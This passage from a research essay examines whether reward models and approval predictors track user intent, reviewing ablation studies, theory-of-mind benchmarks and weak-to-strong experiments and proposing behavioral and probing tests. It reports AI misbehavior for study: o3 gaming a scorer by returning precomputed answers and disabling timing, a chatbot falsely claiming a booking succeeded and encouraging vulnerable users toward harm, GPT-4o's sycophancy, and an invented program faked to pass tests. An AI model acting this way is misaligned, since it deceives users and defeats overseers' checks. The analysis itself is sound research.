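| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, solution labels | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, step labels | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that researchers have overstated how much the models need to understand the question. In one setup, deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.4 points, from 66.5 to 66.1, but that was about a fifth of the 2.1 points the reward model had added. For the Llama model with solution labels, deletion removed 3.0 of 10.4 points, or almost 30 percent. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the 1.5B reward model did 0.6 points better without the question, a difference of three problems.

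The last column is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. A reward model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions whichever question it received. But when given a question from another problem, both Llama models produced worse results than no selection.

Deleting the question may make so little difference because solutions often repeat the relevant parts of it. Someone who reads "five parcels at $4 each cost $20" can roughly reconstruct the question. A reward model that sees only a program with a function named "shipping_charge" can likewise recover most of the user's request. The intent is also the same in all of these problems, since whoever asks wants the correct answer. Deleting the question therefore removes only some of the evidence about what the person wants, and possibly little of it.

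### The part of a score that ignores the request

Preference data about ordinary conversations can also lead a reward model to ignore the request. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that almost every pair of answers in such data appears with only one request. A model can therefore succeed in training by learning which answer is better in general. They replaced the requests in two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong open reward model, with random others. The difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers stayed centered on its original value.

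To measure this tendency, they split the score into two parts:

r(request, answer) = r₁(request, answer) + r₂(answer)

The second part, which they call the prompt-free reward, depends only on the answer. For a given pair of answers, let Δr be the difference in total score and Δr₂ the difference in prompt-free reward. Mao and colleagues choose Δr₂ so that

average of σ(Δr − Δr₂) = 1/2

where the average runs over the requests that could have led to this pair, with more weight on the likelier ones. Once we subtract the prompt-free part, what remains should favor neither answer until we know the request.

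Suppose two requests are equally likely to have led to a pair of shipping programs, one with long comments and one without. The reward model scores the commented program 3 points higher under the first request and 1 point higher under the second. The prompt-free difference is then 2, because subtracting 2 from each lead leaves 1 and −1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 average to 0.5. The commented program gets these 2 points regardless of the request, and the request adds or subtracts 1. In this example, the request changes the size of the commented program's lead, but the reward model scores that program higher under both requests.

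Mao and colleagues used the split to choose which pairs a reward model trains on at each step. They trained only on the pairs with a small prompt-free difference and put the others back for later. With 300,000 preference pairs and a model based on Llama 3 8B, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, from 72 to 82 percent. With Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 66 to 75 percent. These gains suggest that ordinary training leaves a lot of useful information in the request unused. We can't tell from them exactly how much accuracy the request adds, because the method also changes how often the model sees each example.

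They also built a dataset in which the same two answers appear under different requests with opposite verdicts, so a model that ignores the request should do badly. They took half of SHP, a set of preference labels from Reddit, and added to each example a copy with the verdict reversed and an extra instruction that made the reversal reasonable. For example, if people had chosen the longer answer, the copy included a request for a response "as short as possible", and the shorter answer was labeled better.

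After ordinary training, a small reward model still produced scores that depended mostly on the answer alone, and it strongly favored answers that people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the added copies, which follow a simple length pattern that is easier to learn than the original preferences. The model's RewardBench accuracy was 46.4 percent, compared with 52.0 percent after training on the original data alone. Their method brought it back to 51.6 percent. So a network may fail to use the request properly even when the verdicts in its training data depend on it.

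Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explicitly model intent in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They treat what the person wants as a hidden variable behind the request, and call everything else that shapes an answer an artifact. To measure how well an answer reflects intent, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a language model's internal summary of the request from the answer. A worse reconstruction is supposed to mean that the answer strayed further from the intent. They trained the decoder on 20,000 requests with four answers each, so that what the answers had in common would stand out from differences in style.

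The decoder correctly distinguished original answers from versions rewritten to be longer or more flattering in 87.7 percent of cases. It distinguished the answers people chose from those they rejected in only 48.7 percent of cases, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their measure is independent of the labelers' biases. It could also mean that both answers in most pairs addressed the request, so how closely an answer matched the request did not help predict which one people would prefer.

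Their measure also captures rather little of a person's intent. The summary of a request may include little more than its topic, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can score well when it is on topic but wrong. The faked shipping program would probably score well, since it is recognizably about shipping charges. A judge may approve when a model declines a harmful request, but the refusal may score poorly because it doesn't give the person what she asked for. Lu and colleagues therefore turn the measure off in extreme cases.

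Adding even this thin measure to reward-model training helped somewhat. In one test, the reward model had to choose between a long answer that stayed on topic and one that drifted from the question. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model chose the on-topic answer 50 percent of the time, and the one trained with the measure chose it 64.2 percent of the time. The comparison appears to use only about a hundred pairs, so each figure could be off by roughly 10 points. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent.

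### Length, style and formatting

Reward models are known to favor long answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which need more words. A reward model can then learn to reward length itself, which is much easier to detect than useful detail.

Mao and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by building a dataset in which people had chosen the longer answer in 80 percent of the pairs. The part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt quickly became higher for long answers, even in pairs where people had preferred the short one. RewardBench accuracy was 50.6 percent after ordinary training and 55.8 percent with their method.

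Lu and colleagues tested reward models on longer and shorter versions of answers with the same content. A model unaffected by length would score about 50. The ordinary model scored 24.6, so length affected its choices, while the one trained with their measure scored 48.0.

Sometimes the shortcut comes from a mistake in preparing the data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reexamines the public code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning different people's preferences. A preprocessing error had left a formatting cue in every pair that was enough to identify the preferred answer. LoRe's accuracy on new pairs was about 98 percent with the cue and about 59 percent without it, no better than the reward model it started from. Someone who saw only the 98 percent could have concluded that the method had learned a lot about what people want.

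Much of what predicts a preference also seems to be visible early in an answer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to give a meaningful score at every point in an answer, not only at the end. His largest model picked the preferred answer 93.6 percent of the time when given both answers in full, and 88.9 percent when given only the first half of each. Tone, layout and general competence often show within a few lines, while a program's failure on a sixth order may not. But some serious mistakes also come early, so these figures don't separate style from substance.

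### What the score inherits from pretraining

A reward model doesn't learn everything it uses from ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every entry in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer.

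Models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than models built on Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models' word probabilities, before any preference training.

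They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the gap between the two families, and that wasn't enough to do the same between either family and a third, Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve the original language model's abilities.

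*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the language model they were built on, and that this effect is separate from the effect of their preference data.

These findings count against the strictest version of the direct route, in which a reward model learns approval from ratings alone. Preference data probably contain few questions about the greatest thing ever, so the pretrained network's tendencies strongly influence the score. But a preference for the word "freedom" is not the judge's intent or her approval, so the findings don't show that reward models inherit a model of what people want. They do make it more plausible that such a model, if pretraining had produced one, could remain after training on ratings.

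Pretrained models can also predict many preferences before being trained as reward models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) compares models prompted for a verdict with models trained on preference data. Llama 3 8B scored 70.7 on RewardBench with prompting and 83.6 after preference training. On ordinary chat pairs, it scored 93.6 percent with prompting and 99.4 percent after training. These scores don't show whether the prompted model used knowledge of what people want or of which answers get praise, because pretraining text teaches both.

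### When the request decides the verdict

One category of RewardBench, called Chat Hard, contains many pairs in which the worse answer is a polished reply to a slightly different request, so a scorer that looks only at polish can do worse than chance. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* reports that preference training raised Gemma 2B's overall score from 50.2 to 72.8, but its accuracy on Chat Hard went from 42.3 to 40.8 percent. The small model became much better at predicting approval on common data but stayed below chance on these pairs. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 44.3 to 65.1 percent, so the larger model did learn something that helped.

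*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for how well reward models handle diverse preferences. Each item has four answers in different styles and four requests, each of which fits one of the answers, so the right answer in every comparison depends on the request. For the term "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition fits a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop fits a long, casual one.

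A scorer that isn't given the request has to rank the same answer higher in both cases, so it gets one right and one wrong, or 50 percent overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 70.0 percent, and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 64.7 percent. Using the request therefore adds about 20 points for the newer model and 15 for the older one, out of a possible 50. The newer model would get the same score if it judged 40 percent of the comparisons correctly and guessed the rest.

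In an example from Nikulkov, someone asks for the first ten numbers of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. When the answer continues to an eleventh number, the reward model lowers its score. The eleventh number is a mistake only because the person asked for ten.

Scoring the answer alone can't explain these results, but a reward model can use the request without modeling the user's intent. It may only need to connect "precise legal definition" with a formal tone to do well on RMGAP. To catch the faked shipping code, it would have to infer that the user wants correct charges for orders outside her tests, which she may never mention in her request.

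### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' clicks. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

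The company's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The trial could easily miss the problem because it also measured how users responded to the answers. A user who asks for an opinion of her business plan probably wants to know its weaknesses, but she may still click thumbs up after reading that it is brilliant.

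The episode is good evidence that optimizing for approval can reduce how well a deployed model serves users' intent. It tells us less about how the reward signal predicted approval. A reward model could score the flattering answer highly because it had learned directly that agreement gets a thumbs up, or because it predicted that the user would mistake praise for an honest opinion. OpenAI also changed other things in the same update, including how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't isolate the effect of the user ratings from its account.

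### What a working shortcut implies

Mao and colleagues found that scores barely depended on which request came with a pair of answers, while the Llama reward models in Xu and colleagues' experiment failed when given the wrong question. The answers may explain the difference. In ordinary preference data, one answer is often better written or more informative, and would be the better response to many different requests. The Llama models had to choose between attempts at the same problem, so general quality was less useful and the match with the question mattered more.

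If a predictor does well without the request, then good predictions on that data don't require estimating intent from the request. The ten-line script that checks for passing tests showed this for a narrow task, and predictors based on length and polish show it for much common preference data. The claim that good approval predictors must represent intent can therefore apply only to data like RMGAP, where the same answer deserves different verdicts from different people.

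The model may still represent intent. When researchers deleted the question, the Llama model with solution labels kept 7.4 of its 10.4 points of benefit, which alone would have suggested that it relied mostly on the solutions. But giving it the wrong question removed the whole benefit, so the question could still strongly affect its scores. Similarly, a reward model for shipping programs could have learned in pretraining to estimate what the user wants, even if its score depends only on the five green marks because they were enough to predict the clicks.

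## Testing by behavior whether a predictor uses intent

If a reward model's score depends only on five green marks, the score should stay the same when the user wants something else. To check this without looking inside the model, a tester can start from the same output each time, change one fact about the output or the judge, and record how the score changes.

### Four changes to one case

A case consists of the request, some background about the judge, the output, and what the judge has seen of it. For a chat model, the forecast is the probability it gives to "thumbs up" when the prompt asks how she will react. For a reward model, it is the score. The tester records the forecast for the original case and then makes four changes, going back to the original before each one:

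1. Change what the judge wants, and leave the output alone.
2. Change what she knows. For example, a colleague reads the code and tells her that it only looks up the five answers.
3. Change whether the output has a hidden flaw. The tester replaces the faked code with code that calculates charges, and keeps everything the judge has looked at the same.
4. Change the surface cues, for example by adding a friendly opening and three paragraphs that repeat what the answer already said.

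The tester can add or remove a flaw without editing the code. A program that charges $4 per parcel is correct if the carrier has a flat rate and wrong if the carrier charges by weight, so the tester only needs to change a line about the carrier that the judge hasn't read.

| Change | Forecast based on wants and beliefs | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wants something else | Changes if the new want calls for a different verdict | Hardly changes |
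| The judge learns of the flaw | Changes if the flaw matters to her | Hardly changes, unless the news itself contains negative words |
| The output gains a flaw she can't see | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless the flaw comes with a visible cue |
| The answer becomes longer and friendlier | Changes only as much as such wording sways her | Changes a lot |

The tester then has to combine the changes, because the effect of what a judge knows depends on what she wants. Suppose a shop owner and an instructor send the same request for a shipping calculator. The shop owner wants a program that works. The instructor hopes to catch a model cheating so she can show her class an example. The table gives invented forecasts of the chance, in percent, that each judge will click thumbs up. Its last column shows a reward model whose score follows intent, meaning whether the judge got what she wanted.

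| Judge | What she knows | Program | Wording | Uses wants and beliefs | Direct | Score follows intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Five green marks | Calculates | Brief | 88 | 70 | 90 |
| Shop owner | Five green marks | Faked | Brief | 88 | 70 | 8 |
| Shop owner | Colleague told her | Faked | Brief | 6 | 67 | 8 |
| Instructor | Five green marks | Faked | Brief | 15 | 69 | 92 |
| Instructor | Colleague told her | Faked | Brief | 92 | 66 | 92 |
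| Shop owner | Five green marks | Faked | Long, friendly | 91 | 90 | 8 |

The predictor that uses wants and beliefs gives the same forecast for the faked and the genuine program when the shop owner knows only about the green marks. Her colleague's news lowers its forecast from 88 to 6, and the same news raises its forecast for the instructor from 15 to 92. The direct predictor's forecast changes by at most 4 points across these comparisons, but by 20 points when the answer becomes long and friendly.

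The reversal for the instructor is the most useful part of the test. A predictor might lower its forecast for the shop owner only because words like "faked" usually appear with complaints. It would then lower its forecast for the instructor too, even though she was hoping for this news.

A reward model is harder to test because its input normally contains nothing about the people who rated the answers. The tester can state in the request what the user wants and how the answer will be checked, such as "I'll only run the five tests" or "a programmer will check every line". But if the training ratings came from hired raters who never checked any code, a score that stays the same whichever sentence is used may still predict their verdicts accurately. The tester therefore also needs real verdicts from the relevant judges on at least some of the cases.

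The test most directly addresses whether predicting approval requires using intent. If a predictor is accurate over a wide range of cases but its predictions don't change when judges want something different, then accuracy over that range doesn't require using intent. To find out whether a model learns intent before approval, researchers would repeat the test on copies of the model saved during training. To compare how simple the two are to learn, they would count the ratings a pretrained model needs before its score follows each one.

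### Wording that signals approval

A description of what a user wants can also reveal whether she will approve. For example, the sentence "She has been hoping for exactly this kind of program" predicts a thumbs up whatever the program does. A direct predictor would raise its forecast after reading it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the predictor had understood what she wants.

Comparing both judges before and after the colleague's news removes most of this problem. In the invented table, the forecast for the shop owner from the predictor that uses wants and beliefs is 73 points above its forecast for the instructor before the news (88 − 15) and 86 points below it afterward (6 − 92), so the gap changes by 159 points. If a cheerful phrase in the shop owner's description raised every forecast for her by 5 points, the gaps would be 78 and −81, and the change would still be 159. The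 direct predictor's gap is 1 point both before and after the news, so it does not change.

This works only if the cheerful phrase has the same effect before and after the news. A forecast near 0 or 100 percent can move only slightly closer to that limit, so comparing log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is better than comparing percentages. With a reward model, the tester can use the scores directly, because in the Bradley-Terry formula the difference between two scores is the log-odds of choosing one response over the other.

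Another check is to ask for a forecast from the judge's description alone, without the output. If the forecast is still higher for the shop owner, the description's wording accounts for at least some of the difference.

### Cases that resemble the training data

A model can also pass by recognizing a familiar story. In the classic test of false belief, Sally puts an object somewhere, someone moves it while she is away, and the participant has to predict where she will look. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a participant can pass by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally. The paper distinguishes associative theory of mind, a learned mapping from such cues to behavior, from causal theory of mind, an understanding of mental states as causes of behavior. The behavior-reading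 chimpanzee raises the same problem, and language models have also been trained on many versions of Sally's story.

One remedy is to test the same logic in two unfamiliar settings, as *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) does. In the first, a character stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what the character believes is in each container, which fruits he likes, and what the containers actually hold. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of likes and nine of contents make 243 prompts. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Like the hidden flaw, the real contents shouldn't affect the prediction, because he can't see them.

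Muchovej and colleagues compared the predictions with those of several simple rule-based models. One combined the character's likes, his beliefs and the effort of crossing the room, and each of the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the complete model. But the complete model chooses the nearby box in 85 percent of cases, so a predictor that always answered "box" would also score well. A test of approval has the same weakness if most of its cases deserve a thumbs up.

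The second setting was a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Genres replaced fruits and waiting replaced walking, so each case had an exact counterpart in the first setting. GPT-4o's predictions still matched the complete model best, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a model that ignored beliefs. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48, but it should be near 1 if GPT-4o used a general account of wants and beliefs.

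Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task by describing an action and asking what the character believed or liked. GPT-4o's answers about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the settings, but its answers about likes correlated at only 0.18. So its estimates of what the character liked depended heavily on the story around him.

This experiment bears on the claim that predicting approval requires first modeling intent, but doesn't refute it. GPT-4o's predictions resembled those of someone who uses wants and beliefs, and it apparently made them without a general account of either. But its predictions carried over poorly to a setting with the same logic, and the claim is about predictors that stay accurate across many settings. The experiment used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models may do better.

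### Knowing what someone knows without using it

If a model is asked what the judge wants, a correct answer shows that it can infer the judge's intent, but the model may still predict the judge's approval without using that inference.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of gap for what people know. The researchers had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all considered valid. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. Each story comes with three questions, in this case whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would get half the answers right.

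| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3 percent is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was making a systematic mistake. It judged Mary as if she knew about the mold. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbor sees only the toolbox. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control.

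In the shipping test, a reward model that makes this mistake, predicting ratings as if judges had all the information it has, would forecast low approval for the faked program even when the shop owner has seen only green marks. The forecast would then match the last column of the invented table, because a fully informed judge approves only of what she wants. The model would therefore follow intent by accident. Training on real ratings should remove this mistake, since judges who don't know about a flaw often click thumbs up.

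Gu and colleagues then tried to improve the performance of three of the models. Reminding GPT-4o of its own answer about what the character knew raised its accuracy at predicting behavior from 49.5 to 82.8 percent, and the same reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9 percent. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 62.8 percent.

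The reminder's large effect somewhat supports a moderate version of the necessity claim, since the models predicted behavior much better once they took the person's knowledge into account. It also shows that a model can have this information and not use it. The stories provide less evidence about whether models use a person's wants, because hardly any shopper wants moldy chips. A test of intent would need some characters who do, such as a biology teacher collecting mold samples.

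In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply their knowledge of mental states or have it and fail to use it. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. A reminder raised behavior accuracy to 63.2 percent. The researchers also trained a small set of added parameters on an answered question from a related story just before each test question, which raised behavior accuracy to 37.1 percent alone and 69.7 percent with the reminder.

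Showing Llama the answered question in its prompt raised its accuracy at predicting behavior about as much, to 66.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 percent, even though both tasks depend on what the person knows. Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, because the examples and reminders supply some of it.

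The way a tester collects answers also matters. Gu and colleagues reported 88.1 percent on awareness and 38.5 percent on behavior for Llama 3.1 8B. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Anyone comparing two predictors should therefore collect their forecasts in the same way.

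### A model that disowns its own solution

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar gap in a model's behavior. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scoring program compared the program's output with a correct answer and measured its speed. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step the scoring program needed to measure the running time.

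METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating did fit the user's intention. On another task, which METR ran 20 times with each version of the prompt, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 still gamed the score in 14 of 20 runs.

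The finding is limited evidence on whether predicting approval requires modeling intent. It shows that o3 could get a high score without serving the user's intent, and that it could correctly state it wasn't serving it. But o3 was trying to satisfy a program, not a person, so the case involves no human approval. METR also asked about intention after o3 had produced the plan, and o3 may have worked out the answer only then. Someone testing an approval predictor can reduce this problem by asking it in separate conversations to forecast the judge's approval and to say what the judge wants, then checking whether it tends to get both wrong in the same cases.

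### Taking away the instructions

Another way to test a predictor is to remove information that it should need. Researchers have done this with Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model in *Centaur* (2024). They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized models from psychology. A choice in an experiment is an act, like a click, so the question of whether an approval predictor uses intent also applies to Centaur. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition.

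Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and altered its input. In one of them, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and earn points for good decisions. Liu and Ding used three altered versions:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw, chose and earned.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
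- They deleted everything except the participant's past choices.

When Liu and Ding deleted or replaced the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. It also beat them on two of the four when given only the past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But it predicted significantly better with the original input, so it made some use of what they had removed.

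The result with the false order is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants in the record had never received that order and kept pressing other keys, so anyone predicting their next choice would be right to ignore the order. Deleting the instructions also leaves much of the evidence about what people want, because the record still shows them earning points and adjusting their choices. Similarly, the reward models that scored solutions without the question still had evidence in the solutions of what was asked.

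Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these sources of information more carefully. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and then removed parts of the input, using eight of the models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − loss with full input)

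Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from guessing. Suppose there are two options, so guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.40 with the full input and 0.45 without the instructions, R is 0.24 / 0.29, or about 0.83. The model keeps about 83 percent of its advantage over guessing when the instructions are removed.

| Input | Average R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
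| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with what participants saw and earned replaced by phrases like "some points" | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

A negative R means the model did worse than guessing. So these models depended heavily on what participants had seen and earned, and past choices alone were not enough on average. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions in an experiment with independent trials, but it did affect them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

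These results make the charge of pure shortcut learning less convincing, although they come from smaller models, not Centaur. The most important test of the necessity claim would give a model two participants who saw the same things but wanted different results, and none of this work did that. If nearly everyone in an experiment wants points, a model can predict that people will choose the option that earned more without estimating what they want.

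The Centaur studies also show why a tester needs unfamiliar cases. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted about as well as a specialized model on a task from its training data, but worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in that data. Similarly, after training, all fourteen models in Oh and Gobet's study predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best untrained model, but only three did so in new experiments.

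### Users who reward different answers

Training a model to win approval can reveal which differences between judges it learns to use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, described as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, rewarded encouragement to go ahead.

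Even when only 2 percent of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues also showed it two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. It gave the dependent user harmful encouragement and the independent one reasonable advice. This is close to the factorial test, because the problem stays the same while the judge changes. The results were similar when the background didn't call these users gullible, so the behavior didn't require an explicit label.

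The model had therefore learned that different people approve of different answers, but it may have done so without modeling their intent. It only needed to link "dependent on the therapist" to "rewards encouragement", without estimating what the user wants from her life or believes about drugs. For this narrow range of users, the experiment counts against the claim that predicting approval requires modeling intent. It also bears on simplicity, because it shows that a model can learn an exception that applies to very few judges. The exception may have had more influence than its 2 percent share suggests, because the training relied on conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

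In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out problematic conversations during training, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Both tactics avoid the thumbs down that follows an admission of failure. The chatbot may be tracking what the user can see, or it may only have learned which sentences get bad feedback. To tell which, a tester could show the user the error message and check whether the chatbot still claims success.

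All the users were language models instructed how to react, and real people may give less consistent clues about what they will reward.

### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

The simplicity and order claims concern what a model learns from flawed labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this by training a small language model on correct labels, having it label new examples, and training a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model should repeat the mistakes if it learns to predict the small model's labels, but should be more accurate than the small model if it learns the task the labels were meant to teach.

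They measured this with the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student gets 70 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student has then recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including the errors, would also get 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

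On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Larger students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent of the gap when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. These results support a version of the simplicity claim, because the intended task seems easier for a pretrained model to learn than another model's mistakes.

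The timing of the student's mistakes is relevant to the order claim. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training data. It seems to have learned the intended task first and some of the supervisor's mistakes later. This fits Tyre's suggestion about early training and the idea that a learner starts from intent and adds corrections one at a time.

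Human mistakes probably wouldn't behave the same way. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior prominently, while their student models may have had no existing features for imitating a small language model. Their early experiments with other kinds of mistakes suggest that students generalize better when the mistakes are hard to imitate. The mistakes of someone who doesn't read code are easy to imitate, and pretraining text contains many examples of such people.

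The results were also much worse on reward modeling, the task closest to predicting approval. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. The labels that counted as correct in that task were people's choices between ChatGPT answers, so a student that recovered the entire gap would have learned human approval, including its blind spots. To compare approval with intent, researchers could use hurried raters as the supervisor and check the student's scores against whether each shipping program charges the right amount.

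## Looking for intent and approval inside the model

If a model's forecast of the shop owner's click stays the same when she wants something else, the model may have no estimate of what she wants, or it may have one that it doesn't use in the forecast. To tell which, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. They have to test whether the activations carry information about what she wants, separately from whether she will approve, and whether changing that information changes the forecast.

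### Building the cases and the probes

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. At any one position in the text, the activations of a layer form a list h of perhaps several thousand numbers. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

P(she wants a working program) = σ(w · h + b)

The researcher trains a second probe in the same way to predict the judge's click.

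In ordinary conversations, some wants go together with approval. People who want a quick fact may be easier to please than people who want a contract drafted, so a probe could seem to detect what someone wants when it is only detecting the expected verdict. The test cases therefore have to pair each want equally often with a thumbs up and a thumbs down. The shop owner and the instructor meet this requirement because the colleague's news about the faked program reverses both their verdicts. Knowing only what a judge wants, or only what she has heard, doesn't help predict her verdict.

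A probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. With thousands of numbers and a few hundred cases, it can fit almost any labels, so the researcher trains probes on shuffled labels to see how accurate they get by chance. The probe might also respond to particular words, such as "shop" or "class". To rule this out, the researcher tests it on new phrasings and compares it with a classifier whose only input is which words the text contains.

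### Removing the want: an invented example

Suppose a language model predicts clicks in a large set of varied conversations with 84 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Suppose also that a probe identifies what the judge wants in 92 percent of new cases. These numbers are invented.

The tester now removes the want from the activations while the model makes its forecast. If w has length 1, the formula for removing it is

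h′ = h − (h · w) w

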